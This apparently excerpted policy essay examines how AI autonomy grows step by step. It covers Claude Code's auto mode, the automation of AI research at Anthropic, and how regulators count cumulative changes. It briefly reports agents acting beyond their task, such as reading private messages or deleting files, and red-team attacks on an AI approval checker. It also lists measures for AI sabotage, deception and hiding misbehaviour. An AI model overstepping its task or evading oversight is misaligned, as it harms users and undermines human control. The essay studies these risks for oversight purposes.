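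The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Programmers may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode.

People can do much better than 13.6 percent in other conditions. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, which it described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. The task was easier in some ways, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds and 18 prompts are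 too few to tire anyone. The result still suggests that the catch rate depends partly on how often an agent asks for approval and how clearly it describes its actions.

The results from Yan's other groups are less encouraging about human review. In one, a model passed only ten actions to the user, including all seven that went too far, and people blocked those seven just 53.9 percent of the time. In another, people wrote their own standing rules in advance and blocked about 40 percent of the actions that went too far. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they usually said yes when it did. Some may have wanted what they approved, since a call to the airport can be useful even if nobody requested it.

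Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

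### The new default

On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and small teams. Large companies and customers using Claude through cloud services could wait a little longer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default in the main versions of Claude Code on every plan.

The change then spread beyond programmers. In September, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was combining its chatbot with Cowork, an agent that carries out whole tasks. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

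The developer Jeroen Vonk had already chosen to move all his work to auto mode by June, at his own risk. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) saw the August change to the default differently, because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

There is a good case for what Anthropic did. It announced the change a week ahead, published its evidence and let users switch back with a keystroke. Auto mode also ignores standing rules that would let an agent run any code, so the change restored a check for many people who had effectively removed theirs. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, built attacks to get past auto mode, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded. That result is mostly due to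 the models, though, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the checks off.

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", which is a weak standard. The average user had learned to click through prompts in a product that asked too often, explained too little and offered a button to stop asking. If the share of people with standing rules grew by a percentage point a week, average oversight was probably also getting weaker, so a replacement would look better the longer Anthropic waited. Safety frameworks that compare each model with the previous one have the same problem, because their baseline also moves.

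A fairer comparison would have included the best manual review that Anthropic could design, with a sandbox to remove most of the prompts and plain descriptions for the rest. That system might still do worse than auto mode, given how badly even fresh testers did, but the published tests don't show whether it would. This matters most for careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic had called auto mode a regression in March. They had no reason to change a default that already required approval, so in August their new sessions began in auto mode, with only a notice in the program. Users who had deliberately set Claude Code to skip all checks got at most an invitation to switch.

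Anthropic also sells the product and gains when people use agents for longer. It reported that teams using auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Its commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, but hardly explains a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent.

The October extension has less published support than the August change. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude Code, whose users can test its work and often undo it. People who use an agent for email or shopping may not be able to do either. According to the February study, software work is unusually easy to supervise.

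### When careful users fall behind

The extra pull requests do not prove that auto mode makes any given team faster, because teams that adopt it may differ from those that don't. But if it does, a programmer who keeps checking everything will look slow. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, built a theoretical model of how this pressure to check less adds up.

In the model, people can use AI in five ways: question its output and work through the reasoning themselves, develop an answer together with it, audit the result before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept its output by default. They switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Someone who cares mostly about getting more work done tends to drift toward accepting everything, because trust rises, checking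 is tedious and unchecked errors go unnoticed. Someone who cares about understanding will delegate more for a while, then pull back after finding mistakes.

Hila treats the collective result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Suppose two programmers depend on each other's code. If both check the AI's work, each gains 3. If both delegate without checking, each gains 2. If only one checks, that programmer gains 1 and the other gains 4. Whatever the other does, each programmer gains 1 more by delegating, so both delegate and end up with 2 instead of 3.

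The model then adds the network effects from Arthur's theory of competing technologies:

value of delegating = (quality of results ÷ effort) + (gain per user × number of users).

Suppose the value of delegating to an AI agent is the quality of the results divided by effort, plus 0.03 for each person who delegates. Effort stays at 2, while quality falls from 10 to 6 as the number of people delegating grows from 1 to 100. Delegating is then worth 10/2 + 0.03 = 5.03 to the first person and 6/2 + 3 = 6 to each of the 100. They have more reason to delegate than the first person had, although the results are worse. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

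Hila assumes the fall in quality rather than measuring it. Quality could fall if errors spread through shared code while people lose the skill to notice them. But much of the damage that coding agents do, such as deleting a user's files, affects the person who gave permission, so that person has a selfish reason to be careful. An automated check could also raise quality if it catches more mistakes than tired people do. The model is most convincing for mistakes that the check misses and that affect someone else, such as a colleague who has to review 25 percent more code.

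Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable. A stubborn minority may keep checking, colleagues can agree on standards, and institutions can require audits or penalize careless work. In August, however, Anthropic, the institution with the most influence over Claude Code's users, made delegation the default and offered an automated check in place of users' own checks.

### The users' choices and Anthropic's choice

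The answers to the four questions differ from person to person. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" has authority over the computer and could refuse, but usually just wants to get on with the job. Few people who allow every Python command can be thinking about everything Python can do. They grant the agent broad autonomy to get a smaller task done. Someone who turns on a setting with "dangerously" in its name is closer to deciding, in the full sense, to grant that autonomy.

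Before August, nobody decided how much autonomy coding agents would have across all users. Anthropic designed the prompts and the ways around them, but the overall level of autonomy came from many separate choices. Anthropic knew by February that approval was declining as users gained experience, and it could have redesigned the prompts. It advised against rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

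Anthropic's August default was a decision in the full sense. Anthropic had the authority to change the setting and could have left it alone, it intended agents to work longer on their own, and it compared auto mode with manual approval. The comparison was too generous to auto mode, which leaves the decision open to criticism, but it was still a decision. Anthropic plainly chose the October extension as well, though it is unclear from what it published whether it made an equally serious comparison for people who are not programmers.

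Users who never noticed the new default did not choose it, though they can still return to manual approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only an AI reviewer as an alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over that reviewer. Claude Code does let users add rules about what the reviewer must never allow.

Going back to approving each action is harder for organizations that have built their work around agents that run without asking permission. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. To go back, Nuro would have to give up the overnight work or pay someone to approve actions through the night.

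## How AI takes over AI research task by task

Nuro's overnight agents help build self-driving cars. AI companies are automating AI research by running agents in much the same way to help build their next, more capable models. If people do less and less of this research, they may lose the understanding they would need to take the work over again.

### Why there may be no moment of handover

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued early in 2026 that the automation of AI research is "unlikely to 'happen' in one recognizably discrete event". He expected it to take place almost entirely behind closed doors. He thought the public might not notice even a large acceleration, because AI was already improving faster than most people could follow.

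AI research includes writing code, running experiments, analyzing the results and choosing what to try next, and AI becomes useful for these jobs at different times. A researcher might ask an agent to debug a training program to save an afternoon, and a team might let agents launch experiments at night to have results by morning. Neither the researcher nor the team needs to ask how much of the laboratory's work people still do. AI will probably take over choosing research directions last. Ball thought that models were weakest at coming up with interesting hypotheses, and that dividing computing power between rival projects involves office politics, which is harder to automate than coding.

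Suppose that a project takes 40 weeks, with ten weeks for each of the four jobs, and that AI can do any job it takes over in almost no time. Handing over the code leaves 30 weeks of work, handing over the experiments leaves 20, and handing over the analysis leaves 10. Each step saves the same ten weeks. But the pace of research, compared with the original, is

40 ÷ 30 = 1.33, then 40 ÷ 20 = 2, then 40 ÷ 10 = 4.

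Letting AI choose the research direction saves another ten weeks, and after that only the supply of computing power limits the pace. A manager who judges each step by the time it saves would see four equal gains, even though the later steps speed up research far more.

Real agents are slower than this, and experiments still take time to run on the chips. There may also be fewer discoveries left to make. Ball cites Dario Amodei's estimate that a company's researchers make its training about four times as efficient each year. Ball writes that ten times as many researchers might increase those gains tenfold, or might only double them or add 20 percent.

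The example shows why "full" automation is a poor trigger for a safety rule. Such a rule would take effect only after the fourth handover, when research was already running at four times its original pace. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, similarly criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

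A rule that took effect when AI did some lower percentage of research tasks would need an agreed way to measure that percentage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could do nearly every research task while one job still done by humans limited the pace of progress. Automating that job might greatly speed up progress but barely change the percentage.

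### How far it had gone by late 2026

AI already writes at least half of the new code at Anthropic and Google, by the companies' own figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that a typical engineer there adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Google has said that AI generates 50 percent of its new code.

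Agents have also become good at some kinds of experiment. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the training of a small language model. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But speed is easy to measure, so an agent can keep trying changes until one works. In a less clear-cut test, agents had to train small open models to do well on a set of benchmarks. The best agents' models scored 25 to 28 percent in spring 2026, compared with 51 percent for versions trained by the models' own developers.

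Clark used evidence of this kind to estimate in May 2026 that there was at least a 60 percent chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. He did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he argued that it might not need to, since most progress comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Clark's company stands to gain if people believe him, but he relied mainly on public results and said he reached his conclusion reluctantly.

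Inventing new methods is a harder test. In one experiment Clark describes, an Anthropic researcher gave a team of agents a direction for AI safety research, and the agents then worked by themselves. They found techniques that beat the baseline Anthropic had designed. But the study was fairly small, and the result did not yet carry over to a production model.

A person had chosen the direction, so the experiment shows only what agents can do once they are given one. Research could still speed up a great deal with people choosing the directions. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a researcher with one good idea and an army of automated junior staff who try countless variations of it.

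Errors can also build up as AI systems train their successors. Clark imagines a technique for keeping AI well behaved that is 99.9 percent accurate. If its errors compound, it would be about 95 percent accurate after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. A manager who judged each handover by the time it saved could easily miss this decline.

### Fourteen ways to measure it

Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, which test what AI could do rather than what companies let it do. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures to fill the gap:

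| Measure | What it counts | Who would collect it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI replicates papers, runs experiments and picks ideas | Companies, outside testers | Long projects with vague goals |
| Team comparisons | How people, AI and mixed teams do on the same research tasks | Companies, outside researchers | Trends, because the human participants change |
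| Planted sabotage | How much deliberate sabotage a company's checks catch | Companies | Whether AI would try it without instructions |
| Misalignment tests | How readily AI deceives, cheats or sabotages | Companies, outside testers | Bad behavior by models that recognize a test |
| Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | What caused the fall |
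| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | Companies, with surveys that outsiders could design | Actual output, which people judge poorly |
| Major decisions | AI's part in decisions on training runs, computing and releases | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Whether the decisions were good |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | Companies, with software that outsiders could build | Mental effort, and thinking away from the screen |
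| Defects | Faults in AI's code and analyses, and when people found them | Companies | Faults that nobody finds |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehavior | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Attempts that succeed in escaping notice |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Automation that makes the remaining human work more valuable |
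| Use of computing | How much computing goes to internal agents, training and customers | Companies, governments, outside estimators | Whether automation or the market caused a shift |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Whether automation, bigger training runs or chip prices caused a rise |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Exceptions, and approvals given without thought |

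The measures are more informative together than alone. Headcount, for example, might stay high until shortly before full automation, because people become more productive while some work still requires them. A steady headcount would be less reassuring if researchers were also spending most of their time checking AI's output. A company that gave AI a bigger part in major decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work would have a clear reason to worry.

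Major decisions and permission lists come closest to showing who is in charge, but they are among the hardest evidence to get from a company because they reveal its strategy and weak points. A permission list can also mislead, since staff may approve requests as automatically as many Claude Code users did.

Nearly all the data would come from the companies, which might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could check the figures or run the surveys. They also concede that many of the measures lag behind events, so there may be less anyone can do by the time the numbers look alarming.

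### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic ran into this delay in the fall of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

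1. Anthropic must observe or expect AI's abilities to improve at double the usual rate. It has to use the higher of two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
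3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which has the same effect as a 9-fold increase in computing power (3 × 3). At double the rate, a company would make two years' worth of gains, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), in one year.

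In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the pace closer to double, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

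METR had access to the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

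METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

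AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower, since it covered only well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Progress had already sped up in late 2025, partly for reasons other than AI. If those reasons alone made progress 20 percent faster and Anthropic counted this as its normal pace, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to 1.58 (1.9 ÷ 1.2), well short of a doubling.

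People outside the company could hardly have seen any of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Even specialists had expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

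Anthropic changed its position twice in just over two weeks, according to the US securities filings compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On October 26 it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration in this way. On November 10 it announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

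Anthropic based that determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. The day before, it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. It also judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its research staff. A policy that covered only full replacement would therefore not have applied yet, even though Anthropic believed its progress was doubling.

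Using forecasts is sensible, because test results show only how fast a company was going some months earlier. But forecasts also make the judgment hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

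Anthropic had narrowed the definition of the threshold in April and again in July, which might have let it avoid meeting the threshold for years. But it declared the threshold met four months later, in the middle of a share sale. This is good evidence that the earlier changes were not simply a way to escape the rule.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under the policy, it plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and reports that at least one outside expert will review. These measures should help people see what the agents are doing, but they don't determine which tasks the company will hand over next. Proposals to limit the speed of AI's self-improvement would run into the same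 measurement problems.

### A public goal reached by private steps

The leading companies have announced that they want to automate AI research. Hyperdimensional describes it as an explicit, public milestone for every frontier laboratory. OpenAI set itself the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Sam Altman expects a full automated researcher by 2028. Google DeepMind has been more guarded, according to Clark, and has mainly endorsed automating research on AI safety. The startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, its core business plan. Investors could read the filing before buying shares in November.

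The leaders of these companies had the authority to choose this goal, and they foresaw much of what it would involve. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took on more of its work. It also considered stopping. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because it believed stopping alone would only change who leads. Its six-week delay in pretraining the next model shows that it could go more slowly. So Anthropic's leaders decided, in the full sense, to automate AI research. OpenAI's leaders probably did too, though they have published less about the alternatives they weighed.

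But a goal does not settle when to hand over each job, or whether to stop partway. A company could let agents write code and run experiments while people kept choosing the direction, but someone would have to decide to stop there. Employees delegate particular tasks just to get their own work done. Nobody chose the point at which progress would double. Staff at Anthropic and METR tried to work out whether it had already doubled, but could not agree on whether it had by July.

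Returning work to people also gets harder as they do less of it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop working directly on the code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors in it, and that a company may employ fewer of them just as agents produce more for them to review. This is another case of Collingridge's dilemma, because early in 2026 companies could still have kept any of these tasks for people without giving up much, but they had little evidence of how much AI would speed up their research. By November Anthropic had that evidence, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its threshold.

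## Reviews that count small changes together

Whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of research depended partly on which earlier pace it treated as normal. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants and the environment have dealt with similar questions for decades. They compare each change with an earlier baseline, so that small changes count together. Few of these baselines are completely fixed, though, and a rule can miss a build-up if its baseline moves at the wrong moment.

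### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

A company can sell many medical devices in the United States without running a clinical trial. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. It may have cleared the predicate for its similarity to a still older device, and so on back to devices that were on sale before May 28, 1976, when the present system began.

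This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing when a company makes a slightly different thermometer. But each device in a chain can resemble its predicate while the newest has little in common with the oldest. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), an implant made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, had 95 devices in its ancestry. As they wrote of the 510(k) route generally, nobody had ever assessed many of the predicates for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results.

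In the ASR, a metal ball moved against a metal cup, and the wear released tiny metal particles into patients' bodies. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 people worldwide received the implant between July 2003 and the recall in August 2010. The FDA's clearance led to only some of these implants, since the company also sold the ASR abroad, including a version that the FDA never cleared.

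A clinical trial might have exposed the problem. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, point out that after nine months the ASR's high rate of repeat operations was evident in Australia's registry of joint replacements. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the registry reported high rates in 2007, three years before the recall. Premarket approval, a stricter route, already existed, although Redberg told UCSF (2013) that it doesn't always involve randomized trials either. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

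FDA staff had the authority to clear each device in the chain, and they used it to decide whether the device was similar enough to an earlier one. It seems nobody with authority decided, based on clinical evidence, that the ASR was safe to implant.

### Changes to a device already on sale

The FDA uses a firmer baseline when a manufacturer modifies a device it already sells. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and it initially makes that judgment itself. Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), it should compare the modified device with the version in its most recent clearance, which may be several versions older than the one on sale. If all the changes since that clearance meet the test when taken together, the manufacturer should apply for a new one, even if the latest change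 was trivial. Otherwise, it records its reasoning and can sell the modified device without a new clearance.

FDA's 1997 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, already counted "the sum of the incremental changes". But when manufacturers made several types of change at once, FDA told them to assess each type separately. In the 2017 version, FDA told them to assess the changes "in aggregate" as well, a step Boeing missed with MCAS. FDA also warned that one change may really be several. For example, a manufacturer that switches from machining a metal part to stamping it may need a different grade of steel, and the part's dimensions may become less exact.

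This baseline lasts only until the next clearance, when the newly cleared version replaces it. The guidance can therefore catch a build-up of changes that the FDA has not seen, but it could not have stopped the series of clearances that led to the ASR, because the FDA had accepted the earlier devices. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer get a plan of future changes approved in advance, which is useful for AI software that the manufacturer expects to retrain. Anyone who later uses a device approved with such a plan as a predicate must use the version the FDA reviewed, before the planned changes.

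### What a nuclear plant may change by itself

Operators of American nuclear plants constantly replace valves, rewrite procedures and run tests. Their baseline is the final safety analysis report, a long document that explains how the plant would withstand various accidents. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets an operator make a change alone if the change leaves the technical specifications in the plant's license intact and meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs approval in advance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would:

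- make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent, or more than minimally worse;
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely, or more than minimally worse;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the methods that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

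The operator must write down why none of the criteria applied to each change it makes without prior NRC approval. It must send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends.

The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Before then, even a possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident required approval, which the NRC had come to regard as a burden with no clear benefit. In the Federal Register (1999), it explained how to apply the new standard to the radiation dose that an accident would cause:

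largest increase allowed = 10% × (legal limit − present dose).

The total must also stay within a lower guideline that the NRC sets for some accidents. In one of its examples, a fuel-handling accident would give a person at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The legal limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. A change that raises the dose to 65 rem needs approval because it adds 40 rem, and the rule allows an increase of only 27.5 rem.

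Two unrelated changes could produce the same increase without approval. The first might add 25 rem, raising the dose from 25 to 50. The allowance for the next change would then be 10 percent of the 250 rem remaining below the legal limit, or 25 rem, so a second change could raise the dose from 50 to 65. The baseline moves because, as the NRC wrote, operators must judge a change against the plant as it now is, "not the facility as originally described". Successive changes cannot raise the dose above the fixed guideline of 75 rem without approval. For accidents with no such guideline, the allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the legal limit. If control room staff would receive 4 rem and their limit is 5, the operator can add only 0.1 rem without approval.

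A moving baseline can also penalize an operator for making a plant safer, as some operators complained in 1999. Suppose a better filter cuts a dose from 50 rem to 20. A later change that brings it back to 50 adds 30 rem, more than the 28 now allowed, so the operator needs permission for a dose that the NRC had previously accepted.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would loosen 50.59. Operators could use calculated probabilities to show that a change makes an accident no more than minimally more likely. They could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they followed an accepted program for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or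 early in 2027.

Probabilities would be easier to add up over a series of changes than judgments like "minimal". The new freedom over methods is more worrying, because a different method can produce a lower risk estimate for a plant that has not changed. The NRC answers that modern methods are more accurate, which may well be true. But an operator that changes the plant and the method together will need to recalculate the risk before the change with the new method to know how the plant change affected risk.

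### Adding up everyone's effects on the environment

The rules for devices and reactors add up changes made by one company. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, American environmental law also counted the actions of others. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them, and the White House Council on Environmental Quality explained how in regulations published in the Federal Register (1978). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) defined a cumulative impact as a project's effects when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Under this definition, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Another provision, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), barred agencies from making a project look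 insignificant by splitting it into small parts.

In a report kept in the Clinton White House archive, the council quoted the ecologist William Odum, who had used Kahn's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" for this kind of damage. The report also noted that more than 400 federal, state and local agencies might make decisions affecting a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. A road agency that studied only its own road would miss the combined effect of those decisions.

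The law only required agencies to study the total effect, and they could still approve a harmful project afterward. The baseline was also less demanding than the definition suggests, because in 2005 the council advised agencies that they could usually account for past actions by describing the present state of the environment, without listing what each action had done. This was practical, since nobody can reconstruct every decision about a river, but agencies could then easily treat a half-drained wetland as the starting point.

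The first Trump administration removed the definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the council announced the repeal of all its regulations under the act. The repeal took effect that April, and the council confirmed it in January 2026. The act remains in force. It requires agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a proposed action but does not mention cumulative effects. The council has advised agencies to consider foreseeable effects whether or not they might be called cumulative.

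In May 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* narrowed what courts can demand of environmental reviews. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the board. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should largely defer to the agency's judgment about how far a review should extend.

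The ruling still allows agencies to add up effects, and *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) still requires an agency to consider related proposals together if they are before it at the same time. But an agency that approves similar projects years apart now faces much less pressure to consider their combined effects.

### When AI companies must test again

The first safety frameworks from the leading AI companies had numerical triggers for new tests. They used effective computing power, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a model trained with it counts as having had twice as much. All three companies later replaced the number with a judgment:

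| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase, or three months of further improvement (2023) | A risk report every three to six months, with an added discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | A twofold increase, or a major breakthrough in methods (2023) | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly significant gain in ability (April 2025) |
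| Google | A sixfold increase, or three months of further training progress (2024) | A meaningful new ability or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

Anthropic's October 2024 version used the same kind of baseline as the FDA, comparing a new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The threshold for new tests was a fourfold improvement. Six successive improvements of 30 percent would have triggered them, because together they multiply to 4.8 (1.3⁶), although each is far below the threshold alone.

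The companies had some reason to drop the numbers. Effective computing power is difficult to calculate, and reinforcement learning or a new tool can make a model much more capable in ways that a figure based on pretraining would not reflect. A company that uses its judgment can respond to such gains, but it can also decide that a gain was not material, as Google did with Deep Think. OpenAI's wording for updates is especially weak against drift because it applies to unexpected jumps and does not specify which earlier version to compare with. Anthropic's schedule is stronger because a report is due on a set date whether or not anyone has noticed a change, and each report has to cover the models as they are at that time.

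European rules give the companies less freedom. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Before releasing a powerful model, a signatory must assess its risks and send the EU's AI Office a report. It must update the report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company therefore measures changes against its last written case for the model's safety.

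The code also has a shortcut like the 510(k) route. A company can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not raise materially different dangers or have known differences that would increase the risk, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. That last condition is much stricter than substantial equivalence, because measured ability could not rise much even over a long chain of such comparisons.

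The choice of reference model is a weaker point. The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full process, but a model that was on the market before the code appeared can also qualify if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Devices from before 1976 got a similar exemption, which led to some of the ASR's problems. The exemption for AI models should matter less over time, because new frontier models soon score higher than any model from early 2025.

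The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the assessment that showed the system met the act's requirements. The act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That first assessment is the baseline for judging changes. But the definition refers to "a change" and does not require providers to add changes up, so a provider could miss a gradual loss of accuracy by examining only its latest update instead of checking the whole system against the requirements.

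A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, the company generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This baseline is fixed, but the rule applies to each company separately. If five companies modified a model in turn, each using a tenth of the original computing power, they would together use half of that original amount, yet apparently none of them would cross the threshold. No AI rule yet counts the small contributions of everyone involved, as the 1978 definition did.

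### One series of updates, three baselines

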